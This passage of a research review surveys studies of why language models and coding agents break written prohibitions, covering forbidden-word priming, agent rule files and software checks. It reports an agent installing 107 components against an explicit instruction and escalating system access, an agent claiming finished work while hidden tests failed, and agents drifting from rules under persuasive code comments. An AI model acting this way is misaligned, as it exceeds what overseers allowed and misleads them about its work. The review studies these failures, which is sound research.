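The main advantage of reflecting afterwards is that the agent doesn't have to imagine the right failure in advance. It can discover some facts, such as that a website is blocked, only by trying something. Storing lessons from such failures can then help it anticipate errors on later tasks. PreFlect stores the lessons in a written list, while Hong and colleagues store them by updating the model. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains a model to explain its past attempts, then has it act on new tasks without a reflection step. The lessons are in the model's weights, so they take up no space in its context.

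Software can block some errors without the model having to anticipate them or reflect on them afterwards. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that the most frequent failure in short planning problems was choosing an action that the rules did not allow, and it recommends software that blocks such actions. Blocking works before any damage occurs and does not depend on the model's judgement, but it requires rules that someone can write down.

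### Comparisons at equal cost

Methods that anticipate errors or reflect on them use extra model calls, which could also improve results if the agent used them for more attempts. Huang and colleagues showed this problem with a method in which copies of a model debate an answer. On GSM8K, a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0 per cent, but a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2 per cent. The debate had looked effective only because earlier work compared it with a vote over fewer responses.

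Recent results also show that spending more does not guarantee better planning. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* found that, across four models, the most expensive strategies cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without improving average success. No way of prompting or organising the agents was reliably best, and performance depended mainly on the model.

Hong and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. Their full method took about three times as long per step as the agent without reflection, so they gave that agent three times as many steps, but its success rate stayed below 9 per cent. They also tested a search that looked several actions ahead but did not learn from the results. It reached 15.4 per cent, less than half the full method's score, and used five to eight times as much compute. Neither extra time nor looking further ahead made up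 for not learning from results.

Even this does not settle whether foresight or hindsight is better by itself, because neither Hong and colleagues nor the other studies compared the two alone at equal token budgets. A fair test would give both the same token budget and the same information about past errors, and would include a third agent that used the whole budget on fresh attempts.

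## Why do models sometimes do what they were told not to do?

Models are most likely to break a prohibition when the forbidden thing is what they would otherwise have produced. Naming the forbidden thing can make it even more likely to appear, but this happened in only about a quarter of the failures in the most detailed experiment on the subject. More often, the prohibition had too little effect. Negative instructions are common enough for this to matter in practice. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that roughly 31 per cent of prompts in a large collection from program code contained at least one. Most experiments, though, test forbidden words rather than the forbidden assumptions a planner has to avoid.

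### How strongly the model favours the forbidden word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each called for a one-word answer, including unfinished idioms, facts, everyday knowledge and surreal sentences. Each prompt had two versions, one that only asked for the answer and one that also told the model not to use the expected word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt that included the prohibition, 40,000 in all, and counted any answer containing the forbidden word as a violation.

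The main predictor of violations was semantic pressure, written P₀. This is the probability that the model's answer begins with the forbidden word when nothing in the prompt forbids it. It adds up the probabilities of variants such as "paris" and "PARIS" but leaves out longer words such as "Parisian". The fitted curve is

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

where p is the probability of a violation and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), a function that turns any number into a probability. When P₀ is 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and p is about 6 per cent. When P₀ is 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and p is about 39 per cent. The measured rates were 5 per cent for prompts with P₀ below 0.2 and 44 per cent for those with P₀ of 0.8 or more.

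The curve does not show how sharply the violation rate rose at the highest pressure. The rate was 14, 21 and 22 per cent in the three groups between these extremes, then doubled in the top group. Pressure also poorly predicts the violation rate for any single prompt, since prompts with similar pressure had very different rates.

Even at the highest pressure, the prohibition worked more often than not. The task was unusually hard because the forbidden word was the right answer and the model could reply with only one word. A model that can write a whole sentence can refer to Paris in other ways.

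### Priming and weak suppression

Rana then compared P₀ with P₁, the probability of the same word when the prompt forbids it. If P₁ is higher, the prohibition made the word more likely, an effect called priming. For this analysis, Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model used the forbidden word when it always chose the most likely next token. That happened with 624 of the 2,500 prompts.

Priming occurred in 27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes. Successes were three times as common, so more prompts with priming succeeded (about 240) than failed (170). Prompts with priming failed 41 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for prompts without it. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because the model can't fail in this sense unless P₁ is fairly high.

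The other failures were cases of weak suppression. In 40 per cent of all failures, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent its use. In another 33 per cent, it lowered the probability by less than that or not at all. At high pressure, the average reduction was 0.90 when the model complied and 0.19 when it did not.

Forbidding a word that the model was already unlikely to say brought no benefit on average. In the lowest-pressure group, the prohibition reduced the word's probability by 0.02 in the 942 successes but raised it by 0.41 in the 62 failures, which averages to a very slight rise across all the prompts. Naming the word may not explain all of that rise. These prompts were in the group because P₀ was low, so almost any change to their wording could have raised some of the probabilities. Forbidding an unrelated word would have measured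 the effect of changing the wording, but Rana did not include that test.

To find where suppression fails, Rana estimated how strongly the model favoured the forbidden word after each of its 28 layers. The word became likely only in the last six. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward component, which processes each token separately. In the final layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's score and the feed-forward component raised it. At high pressure, the feed-forward component added 12.4 and attention subtracted 0.8 in failures, compared with 9.7 and 1.2 in successes.

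An intervention on 250 prompts supports this account. Rana replaced the model's internal state in one layer with the state from the same prompt without the prohibition. In the late layers, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 where the model had obeyed the prohibition and lowered it by up to 0.15 where it had not. The late layers therefore carry the effect of the prohibition, which on average made the forbidden word more likely in these failures. But the sample overrepresented low-pressure failures, which are typically cases of priming.

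The model directed more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures, but Rana found the same pattern in 93 per cent of successes, so it is not a useful warning sign. An earlier version of the paper had classified failures by signs like this without checking how often they appeared in successes. Attention shows where a model draws information from, not how it uses that information, and a model may need information about a word to avoid it.

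### The white bear

Priming resembles the finding in psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear may find the thought keeps returning. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar rebound in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to models with 20 billion parameters. Each of their 5,000 prompts named a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. The distracting text was one of three kinds: related to the topic, grammatical but nearly meaningless, or repetitive. The researchers then measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next.

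In most of the models, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long distraction. The effect was strongest with related text and weakest with repetition. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed little or no rebound.

These results don't show that the prohibition backfired. That would require a comparison with a prompt that forbids nothing, but Mann and colleagues calculated rebound by comparing short distractions with the longest ones. A word is often more likely soon after any mention of it, so an instruction to mention sheep might have produced the same pattern as an instruction not to. The researchers prepared matching prompts without the prohibition but didn't use them to calculate rebound.

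They also disabled parts of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. The model has more than 1,000 attention heads, the units that make up its attention components, and 15 to 20 of them typically accounted for at least 80 per cent of the rebound. The heads that most increased the forbidden word's probability were in the middle layers, not the last ones. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so it is still unclear where prohibitions usually fail.

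In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared five kinds of prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for short descriptions, such as of an arctic environment, in 136 contexts covering 17 concepts. The prompt either didn't mention the concept, asked for it, forbade it by name, forbade it by description, or forbade something unrelated. The model mentioned the concept in 10.0 per cent of its texts when it had no instruction about it, and never when the prompt forbade it either by name or by description.

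Simple classifiers could still detect the forbidden concept in the model's internal states, much more readily than when the prompt left it out, though less readily than when the prompt asked for it. The texts also moved slightly closer in meaning to the concept. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, the models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. Similarity rose by only 0.012 on average, and by the same amount whether the prompt named the concept or only described it.

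Rana proposes not naming the forbidden word, for instance by ruling out all cities instead of Paris, but did not test this. It might prevent some priming, but the result above suggests that a description can also bring a concept into the model's internal states.

### Asking, blocking and altering

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used the game Taboo to compare three ways of forbidding words. In Taboo, a player describes a target word for others to guess, without using the forbidden words on the card. The researchers used 194 Italian cards and two open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which they ran with and without reasoning.

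The first method listed the forbidden words in the prompt and also ruled out words with the same root. The second used software to block the words while the model was writing, either by banning matching tokens from the start or by checking each finished word and going back if it was forbidden. The third didn't mention the words in the prompt. It altered Gemma's internal states by steering the model away from the feature most closely associated with each forbidden word.

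The table gives the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules. In the first column of results, the models were not told which words were forbidden.

| Model | No prohibition | In the prompt | Blocked from the start | Checked word by word | Internal states altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 55.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 | not tested |
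| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 | not tested |

An ordinary prohibition worked well when the model could word the description differently. The share of Gemma's descriptions that contained a forbidden word or a related form fell from 64 to 7 per cent. For gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 70 to 25 per cent without reasoning and from 63 to 1.5 per cent with reasoning.

Reasoning may not fully explain that last figure, because only the reasoning runs used a repetition penalty. This setting makes a model less likely to reuse tokens that have already appeared. If the penalty covered the prompt or the reasoning, where forbidden words are likely to appear, it would have made those words less likely in the description.

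Preventing one mistake can make a model more likely to make another. Blocking the forbidden words with software almost eliminated them, but without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b then gave away the target word in 17.5 per cent of its descriptions, compared with 3.1 per cent when the prompt listed the forbidden words. The prompt had never told the model to avoid the target word.

The method also seemed to affect how useful the descriptions were. People guessed the target from 38 per cent of descriptions written with blocking, 31 per cent of those written with altered internal states and 23 per cent of those written with the prohibition in the prompt. The percentages fit samples of only 63, 29 and 64 descriptions, so these differences could be due to chance. All three rates were far below the 85 to 95 per cent for human-written descriptions. Altering the internal states also disrupted the model's language,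 and 45 per cent of those descriptions switched from Italian to another language.

### "Avoid X" or "do Y"

Prompting guides often recommend positive wording. *Claude 4 Prompt Engineering Best Practices* advises telling the model what to do instead of what not to do, for example when the user doesn't want Markdown formatting. It also recommends giving the reason for a prohibition. For example, a user who forbids ellipses can explain that a speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them.

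*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of wording. It asked 13 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to answer 100 short questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. It worded this requirement in several ways and kept everything else the same. The table shows the percentage of answers with the right number of words, leaving out two Gemini models that hardly ever complied.

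| Wording (N is the number of words) | Correct length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1 |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9 |

Negation alone can't explain the results, because the best and worst wordings are both negative. The position of the number seems to matter a great deal. In a further test with nine models, a positive sentence with the number at the end scored 36.7 per cent, compared with 54.9 per cent for the original positive wording and 33.8 per cent for the worst wording in the table.

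Negative wording lowered compliance more when the task was to use a given keyword exactly once. Across six models, 77.4 per cent of answers complied with a positive instruction, 55.3 per cent with a "do not" version and 44.3 per cent with an "avoid" version. In a slightly larger group of models, the share of answers that left the keyword out rose from 22.8 per cent with the positive wording to 58.9 per cent with "avoid". The models may have treated the keyword itself as something to avoid.

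The order reversed when models had to produce JSON, a structured data format, with specified fields and no other text. Only 13.1 per cent of answers complied when the instruction was worded positively, compared with 16.1 per cent for "do not" and 20.6 per cent for "avoid". Positive wording is therefore a reasonable first choice for some tasks, but not a general rule.

The wording affected stronger models too. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first of 11 models with the positive wording, but fifth when the instruction was "Use no word count except N". Zhan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, so its results don't show whether reasoning would make the wording matter less.

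*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gave 15 models sets of constraints that could not all be met. When a prohibition conflicted with a requirement, the models tended to obey the prohibition. But when a concrete instruction to include something conflicted with an abstract instruction to avoid something, they tended to follow the concrete one.

### From forbidden words to forbidden assumptions

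A pitfall in a plan is closer to an abstract prohibition. A planner told not to assume that a document states a total can make that assumption in many different words, or without stating it. Software can't block the assumption as it blocks a word, and no single token's probability can serve as P₀.

The rough counterpart of semantic pressure is how often the planner makes the assumption when no one warns against it. Researchers could estimate this by having a model write, say, 20 plans for the same question without the warning, then compare them with 20 written with it. If the results for words carry over to assumptions, warnings would fail most often when the model is most likely to make the assumption, and would achieve little when it was unlikely to make it anyway. A list of predicted pitfalls probably contains both kinds of assumption.

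The failure rates for forbidden words probably don't apply to planning. In the one-word test, the prohibition ruled out the only good answer, whereas a plan that avoids a bad assumption can still succeed. The description tasks are a better comparison because they also left the models with alternatives. In those tasks, the models usually complied. But a planner can obey the prohibition and still choose another bad approach, much as gpt-oss-20b gave away the target word when it could not use the forbidden ones.

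PPA-Plan addresses this problem with a strategy step, in which the planner works out what to do instead before writing the plan. This step does more than reword a warning in positive terms. Zhan and colleagues compared sentences that all expressed the same requirement, but an instruction to find every mention and count them contains information that the warning about totals does not. If the strategy step helps, the extra information could be the reason.

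There is little evidence that the step helps. Without the new corrector, it made Qwen slightly more accurate but GPT-4o-mini less accurate, partly because more of GPT-4o-mini's plans failed to run. Both models did worse with the step on Kim and colleagues' second measure, how likely an answer is to imply the correct one. Qwen fell from 53.0 to 50.5 and GPT-4o-mini from 60.9 to 51.4. The planner still received the original warnings, so the comparison does not test replacing a prohibition with a positive strategy. Neither measure counts how often a plan made the assumption it was supposed to avoid.

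## Do written prohibitions hold in working agents?

Agents obey most written prohibitions, but not reliably enough for a developer to depend only on text. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which read a file of standing rules at the start of each session. Developers write these files, with names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, to tell an agent how to build and test a project, which conventions to follow and what to leave alone. A prohibition in such a file is an up-front constraint because the agent reads it before planning or writing anything.

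### How often agents follow standing rules

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) linked 621 versions of rule files to 6,541 changes that agents had made in 268 real projects. They then had a model write small programs to test whether the changes satisfied the rules. Overall, agents complied more often than not, but they followed some rules consistently and practically never followed others.

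An agent can also satisfy a rule by doing what it would have done without it. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tried to separate such coincidences from cases where the rule changed the agent's behaviour. For many of their rules, they ran tasks with the rule left out to find the models' default behaviour. They then gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules. The models followed between 72.1 and 85.9 per cent of the rules that applied, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 points below its own average on rules that went against the usual default. Rana found the same tendency with forbidden words, which models used most often when they would have used them without the ban.

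Agents violated prohibitions and upper limits 20.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.8 per cent for requirements and minimums. The two groups contained different rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative wording, but it gives no sign that prohibitions are especially hard for agents to follow. The exact rates are uncertain because a model judged most of the results, and in an earlier check it agreed with people only 69 per cent of the time.

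### Are prohibitions the rules that help?

An agent can follow a rule without doing better work. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rule files help an agent fix bugs. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. They kept only the 58 tasks that the agent had solved in one or two of three trial runs, since rules could hardly change the result on tasks it always or never solved. They then varied only the rule file.

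| Rule file | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0 |
| Hand-written best practices | 63.8 |
| Three files picked at random from GitHub | 63.8 |
| Popular files | 60.3 |
| Files for a different kind of software | 58.6 |
| Files for the right kind of software | 56.9 |
| Popular files with the sentences shuffled | 56.9 |
| Files originally written for Claude Code | 56.9 |

Random rules did as well as carefully chosen ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the presence of rules matters more than their content, perhaps because any instructions make the agent work more carefully. They call this priming, a different effect from a prohibition making a forbidden word more likely.

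The evidence that the files helped at all is weak. The eight results do not differ significantly. Zhang and colleagues rely instead on all seven files beating the run without rules, which would be unlikely if each comparison were an independent coin toss (p = 0.008). But all seven comparisons use the same run without rules, so one unlucky run would make every file look good. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent solved an average of 60.3 per cent without rules over three runs. Two of the seven files beat that average, one matched it and four fell below it.

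The claim in the paper's title comes from a further experiment with 18 hand-written rules and 35 tasks, in which Zhang and colleagues removed one rule at a time. The score fell by more than 5 points when they removed any of three prohibitions: those against refactoring unrelated code (20.0 points), adding new dependencies (8.6) and modifying unrelated files (5.7). It rose by more than 5 points when they removed any of four positive instructions, such as the one to follow the existing code style. Removing any of the other 11 rules, including two prohibitions, made little difference.

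This pattern depends on how large a change must be to count as an effect. With 35 tasks, a change of 5.7 points is only two tasks. The split between positive and negative rules was significant with a threshold of 3 or 5 points (p = 0.029), but not with 7 (p = 0.067) or 10 (p = 0.25). A test that used effect sizes instead of a threshold gave a p-value of about 0.13. Only the ban on unrelated refactoring had a significant effect individually, and that effect would not remain significant after correcting for the 18 rules tested.

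Other results in the same paper count against a general advantage for prohibitions. When given only the ban on new dependencies, the agent failed 4 of 17 tasks that it normally solved, tied for the worst result of any single rule, though about two such failures would be expected by chance. It solved 60.3 per cent of tasks with a file of ten safety rules, a category that Zhang and colleagues define as prohibitions, and 63.8 per cent with ten rules about tools and working methods. With all 18 hand-written rules, it solved 65.7 per cent of the 35 tasks, compared with 68.6 to 74.3 per cent in runs without rules.

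At most, these results support the conclusion that one prohibition, against refactoring unrelated code, probably helped. That rule suits the benchmark, where a small, targeted change can usually fix the bug. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it might not help on tasks that need broader changes.

### When existing code contradicts the rule

In a real project, a rule may conflict with code that the agent can see. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow the rule or the code. They asked agents to add a feature to a small web application. The feature could be written in two equally correct ways, such as returning a task's identifier as a number or as text. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex.

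When the application had no similar code to copy, the four agents had the same preferences and followed them in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code did the opposite, they copied it, also in 359 of 360 runs. The task description had told them to respect the project's conventions, which explains some of this copying.

The location of the existing code mattered more than the amount. Agents adopted a pattern 96 per cent of the time when it appeared in three files for the same part of the application, but only 4 per cent when the three files were for a parallel part.

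Zhu and colleagues then gave Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol guidance that contradicted all the existing code. The table shows the number of runs in which the new code worked and used the requested version.

| Guidance | Successful runs out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A code example | 38 |
| A written rule | 59 |
| Both | 60 |

The rule stated which version to use and that it took priority over the existing code. In a separate test, it succeeded in all 60 runs when placed in the task description and in all 60 when placed in the rule file. In four open-source projects, a similar rule raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

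The existing code only partly explains the zero in the first row. In half of those runs, the requested version was a text identifier, which the agents had never chosen even when there was nothing to copy. The rule therefore overcame both the surrounding code and the models' default choice. But it was a positive instruction, and Zhu and colleagues did not test a prohibition, such as "do not use numbers", or a rule without the statement of priority.

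Following existing code also differs from anchoring on a draft. Existing code shows what a project's developers chose before, so copying it is reasonable until someone asks for something else. The old version wasn't wrong either, since both versions passed the tests. An agent would fit the definition of anchoring only if it kept to the old version after reading the rule. That happened at most once in the 60 runs with a written rule, and twice in the 120 runs on open-source projects.

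An agent's own draft may be harder to override with a rule than existing code is. The agents read the existing code in files, whereas a draft is in the context as the model's own output. Tsui found that models correct errors less often when the errors appear in their own replies. The agents also read the rule before they had written anything. A better test for anchoring would give some agents the rule at the start and others the same rule after they had written the feature in the way it prohibits.

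### The number and placement of rules

Guides for developers often recommend keeping rule files short and placing the most important rules carefully. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) found little support for this advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Sonnet 4.6. The rule file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment, which it never did without being told. McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule from top to bottom, split the instructions across several files, and added a second file that contradicted the rule. None of these changes had a detectable effect on compliance. The evidence for no effect is stronger for length and contradiction than for position and splitting.

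The contradictory instruction prohibited ordinary comments inside functions, yet the agent kept adding the required comment about as often as before. The prohibition may have had so little influence because the requirement was more specific and came with a reason, a code audit.

Compliance did fall as the agent wrote more code, with the odds of compliance dropping by about 5.6 per cent on average for each further function in a session. If that rate were constant, an agent that complied 90 per cent of the time on its first function would comply about 80 per cent of the time on its fifteenth. But much of the decline came within the first three or four functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no clear decline. McMillan had not planned to test for the decline and noticed it during the analysis. Compliance also differed by type of task, with a gap of 26.2 points between two of them.

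The decline could be a mild form of anchoring. Once the agent omits the comment from one function, that function stays in its context as an example to copy, and Zhu and colleagues showed that agents readily copy nearby code. McMillan did not test this explanation. Replacing the agent's earlier functions with versions that include the comment would show whether compliance recovers.

Adding more rules did not reduce the number of tasks solved. Zhang and colleagues gave their agent between 0 and 50 rules, and it solved 59 to 67 per cent of tasks regardless of the number. The choice of rules mattered more, since results with a single rule varied by up to 17 points. But they did not measure whether the agent followed the rules, and McMillan scored only one rule however long the file was, so neither experiment shows that an agent can obey 50 rules at once.

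Each added rule gives an agent another chance to fail, even if it makes the agent no less likely to follow the others. The best model in *Harness-IF* followed 85.9 per cent of the rules that applied. If its failures were independent, it would follow every rule in about 22 per cent of tasks where ten rules applied (0.859¹⁰).

The type of document that contains a rule seems to matter more than the rule's position within a file. In a separate test with nine older models, Huang and colleagues put two conflicting rules in different places and recorded which one the agent followed. Agents gave equal priority to rules in the system prompt (the developer's general instructions), the project's rule file and the user's message. They usually followed these over rules in the descriptions of tools or skills (packages of instructions that an agent loads when needed). Only six of the nine models showed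 exactly this order.

### Guidelines that help with one fault and worsen another

Written guidelines can reduce one kind of unwanted behaviour and increase another. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for side effects of routine coding tasks, such as changes to unrelated files. The researchers added written guidelines to two open-source agents, smolagents and OpenHands, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the percentage of runs with each fault.

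| Fault | smolagents: without | smolagents: with guidelines | OpenHands: without | OpenHands: with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read too few or too many files | 52.2 | 39.3 | 59.9 | 56.1 |
| Deleted files without being asked | 3.3 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Changed code or notes that should have stayed the same | 11.9 | 11.7 | 16.9 | 18.6 |
| Made unnecessary changes to the system | 6.5 | 8.3 | 26.2 | 17.6 |
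| Did not complete the task | 32.1 | 44.0 | 40.1 | 46.9 |
| Average of all 11 faults measured | 12.8 | 13.0 | 18.2 | 17.0 |

Both agents completed fewer tasks with the guidelines. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The guidelines also included positive advice, such as to inspect the relevant files first, so this did not test prohibitions alone. Do and colleagues argue that the agents' tools were too broad. An agent that can only replace a whole file may damage code it meant to keep, however clearly the guidelines prohibit this.

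### The same rule, read in two ways

An agent can also cause harm by obeying a rule too strictly. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents the same 278-word rule file, in which two rules accidentally conflicted. One required a unique key for any request that a user might send twice, such as a payment, and the other required the agent to implement exactly what the task specified. A third rule required the agent to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous.

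Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. The fourth, Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol, required the key in parts of the program where the task had not mentioned it. Its score fell from 99.0 per cent without the file to 67.7 per cent with it. With a neutral file of about the same length, it scored 100 per cent, so the rules caused the drop. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete even though more than half of the hidden tests failed.

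Codex's reading was defensible, and Dhuri's tests were based on the other one. The 11 steps also came from only four projects, in which the first mistake carried over into later steps. The result still shows a risk of any up-front constraint, because if the constraint doesn't fit the task, an agent that follows it more closely does worse.

Dhuri also tested whether the file kept agents from taking forbidden actions, but the results were inconclusive. Three of the agents made a total of 45 runs without the file and 45 with it. Only OpenCode with a DeepSeek model attempted a forbidden action, in three runs without the file and two with it, and separate software blocked every attempt. That software was active in all of these runs because of a set-up error, so they do not show how often an agent would have succeeded without it.

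### Pressure from the surroundings

Text that an agent reads while working can make it less likely to follow a standing rule. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), three smaller commercial models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1) each worked through 12 coding requests in a row under one rule. In some runs, comments in the project's code contained arguments against the rule.

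The models broke the rule more often when the comments were present, and violations often became more frequent as the session went on. In one test, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth request. The agent had also read more of the opposing comments by then, so the experiment does not separate the effect of time from the effect of repeated argument.

Whether models followed a rule depended heavily on its content. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 mostly broke rules that went against security or privacy, such as an instruction to store passwords in the code, and rarely broke rules that protected them. Some of these violations look like good judgement. But Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes broke a rule that protected privacy when under pressure. Each result comes from only ten runs.

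*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a prohibition that failed in ordinary use. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a university laboratory recommended installing a software tool. The lead researcher decided against it, and a second agent told the first not to install it. The first agent acknowledged the instruction. Six hours later, the researcher shared an article about the tool for discussion and then made an ambiguous remark. The first agent took this as approval and installed 107 components without permission. When a step failed, it tried another that needed more system access. The researcher stopped it after about 12 minutes.

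Several things made this more likely. The agent's standing instructions were to ask when uncertain, but also to be resourceful before asking. The instruction not to install the tool was only a message, which no software enforced. The agent had also argued for the tool earlier that day, so it may have been returning to its own first plan. We can't tell from a single incident which factor mattered most.

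### Turning rules into checks

Software can enforce some rules whether or not the model remembers them. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, used language models to turn a rule file into small checking programs. A model first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense by itself. For example, an instruction to use a certain testing tool may apply only to the part of the project named in the heading above it. A coding agent then writes a check to match the kind of rule:

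- For a rule about commands, the check intercepts a forbidden command before it runs.
- For a rule about code, it searches the agent's code for the forbidden pattern.
- For a rule about structure, it examines which parts of the program depend on which others.
- For a principle that no program can test, a model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

When a check fails, the agent receives the rule it broke and, for code, the location of the problem.

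Sharma tested this on 300 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2. The agent could read the rules in all three conditions. In two of them, it also received up to five rounds of feedback, either from the checks or from a critic, Claude Opus 4.5.

| Measure | Rules as text only | Text and a critic | Text and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code with no violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
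| Average time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

The comparison of violations is biased towards the checks, because the programs that guided the agent also scored the results. When the critic judged the final code instead, it found almost no difference, with no violations in 30.1 per cent of the results produced with checks and 29.2 per cent of those produced with text alone. The figures for the critic condition are also doubtful, because the paper reports the same ones (151 clean results out of 300, and an average of 1.01 violations) whether the checks or the critic did the scoring. This looks like a copying error, so the apparent finding that a critic makes compliance worse needs confirmation.

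The number of tasks solved is a fairer measure, since it comes from the benchmark's own tests. The agent solved 13 more tasks with the checks, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031), although most of the gain came from two of the 12 projects. Extra rounds of work can't easily explain the gain, because the agent with a critic was allowed the same number of rounds and solved no more tasks than the agent with text alone.

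The checks also made tasks take 29 per cent longer on average. Of 384 reported violations in existing code that people reviewed, 17 per cent were false alarms. Sharma chose to interpret ambiguous rules strictly, so an instruction to use one package manager blocks all the others everywhere, even if the developer meant it for a single folder. Sharma argues that such a block prompts developers to write clearer rules, but until they do, the agent can't do legitimate work that the check forbids. Dhuri's experiment showed how serious the drawbacks of a strict reading can be.

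Changing the agent's tools is another way to limit what it can do. Do and colleagues gave their two agents five tools for narrow jobs, such as changing one function without touching the rest of the file. The average rate of faults fell from 12.8 to 10.5 per cent in smolagents and from 18.2 to 15.8 per cent in OpenHands. When a second model selected only the tools and guidelines that suited each task, the rates fell to 6.1 and 12.3 per cent. Do and colleagues did not test the selected guidelines without the tools, so it is unclear how much the guidelines contributed. OpenHands also kept its general editing tools and still used them to make changes that no one had requested.

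Blocking a command or withholding a tool prevents an error, whereas a check on code finds the error after the agent has written it. Such a check provides external feedback on a draft, and the agent could still anchor on that draft. In Sharma's experiment, the checks eliminated violations involving commands and structure, and all remaining violations were in the code itself.

The pitfalls that PPA-Plan predicts concern assumptions, not commands or patterns of code, so neither method suits them. Sharma's system would send a warning against an assumption to the model that reviews principles, so enforcing it would again depend on a model's judgement.

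## What else loosens the hold of a first draft?

Starting again without the draft often works better than revising it, especially when a test or a vote can pick out a good answer. Starting again also doesn't require anyone to predict the error, as a list of pitfalls does. The evidence for having the model review its work in a new session is weaker. Training can make models better at revising, but much of the gain comes from better first answers and fewer harmful changes.

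### Reviewing in a new session

*Cross-Context Review* tests hiding a model's earlier reasoning from it by copying the finished work into a new session and asking for a review there. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

In the table, precision is the percentage of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the percentage of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines them into one score, which is high only if both are high.

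| What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session: only the work | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Original session: the full history | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New session: the work and the original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Original session: the full history and a first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The last condition tests whether a new session helps only because it gives the model a second look. A second review in the original session scored well below a review in a new one (p = 0.004). But the review in a new session did not score clearly higher than a single review in the original session (p = 0.26), or than a review in a new session that included the request (p = 0.057). A second review is therefore better done in a new session, but a single review in the original session may work just as well.

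The paper's first version reported significant leads over all three alternatives. The update excludes one run of the single review in the original session, because 92 per cent of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, and no one could confirm that the model had produced them. All three leads would still be significant with that run included, so the conclusion depends heavily on excluding it. The new session also ranked first in only one of the three runs.

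Language also complicates the comparison, because the model reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the new one, and the scoring compared its findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. The study measured only whether the model found errors, not whether its revisions were better. The errors were also planted, so the original session lacked the reasoning that leads a model to its own mistakes. A new session is supposed to remove that reasoning.

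A reviewer in a new session reads only about 5,000 tokens, while a typical production session contains more than 50,000. But the reviewer lacks the reasons behind the work, which is also a risk when an agent's history is shortened.

### Many answers and a vote

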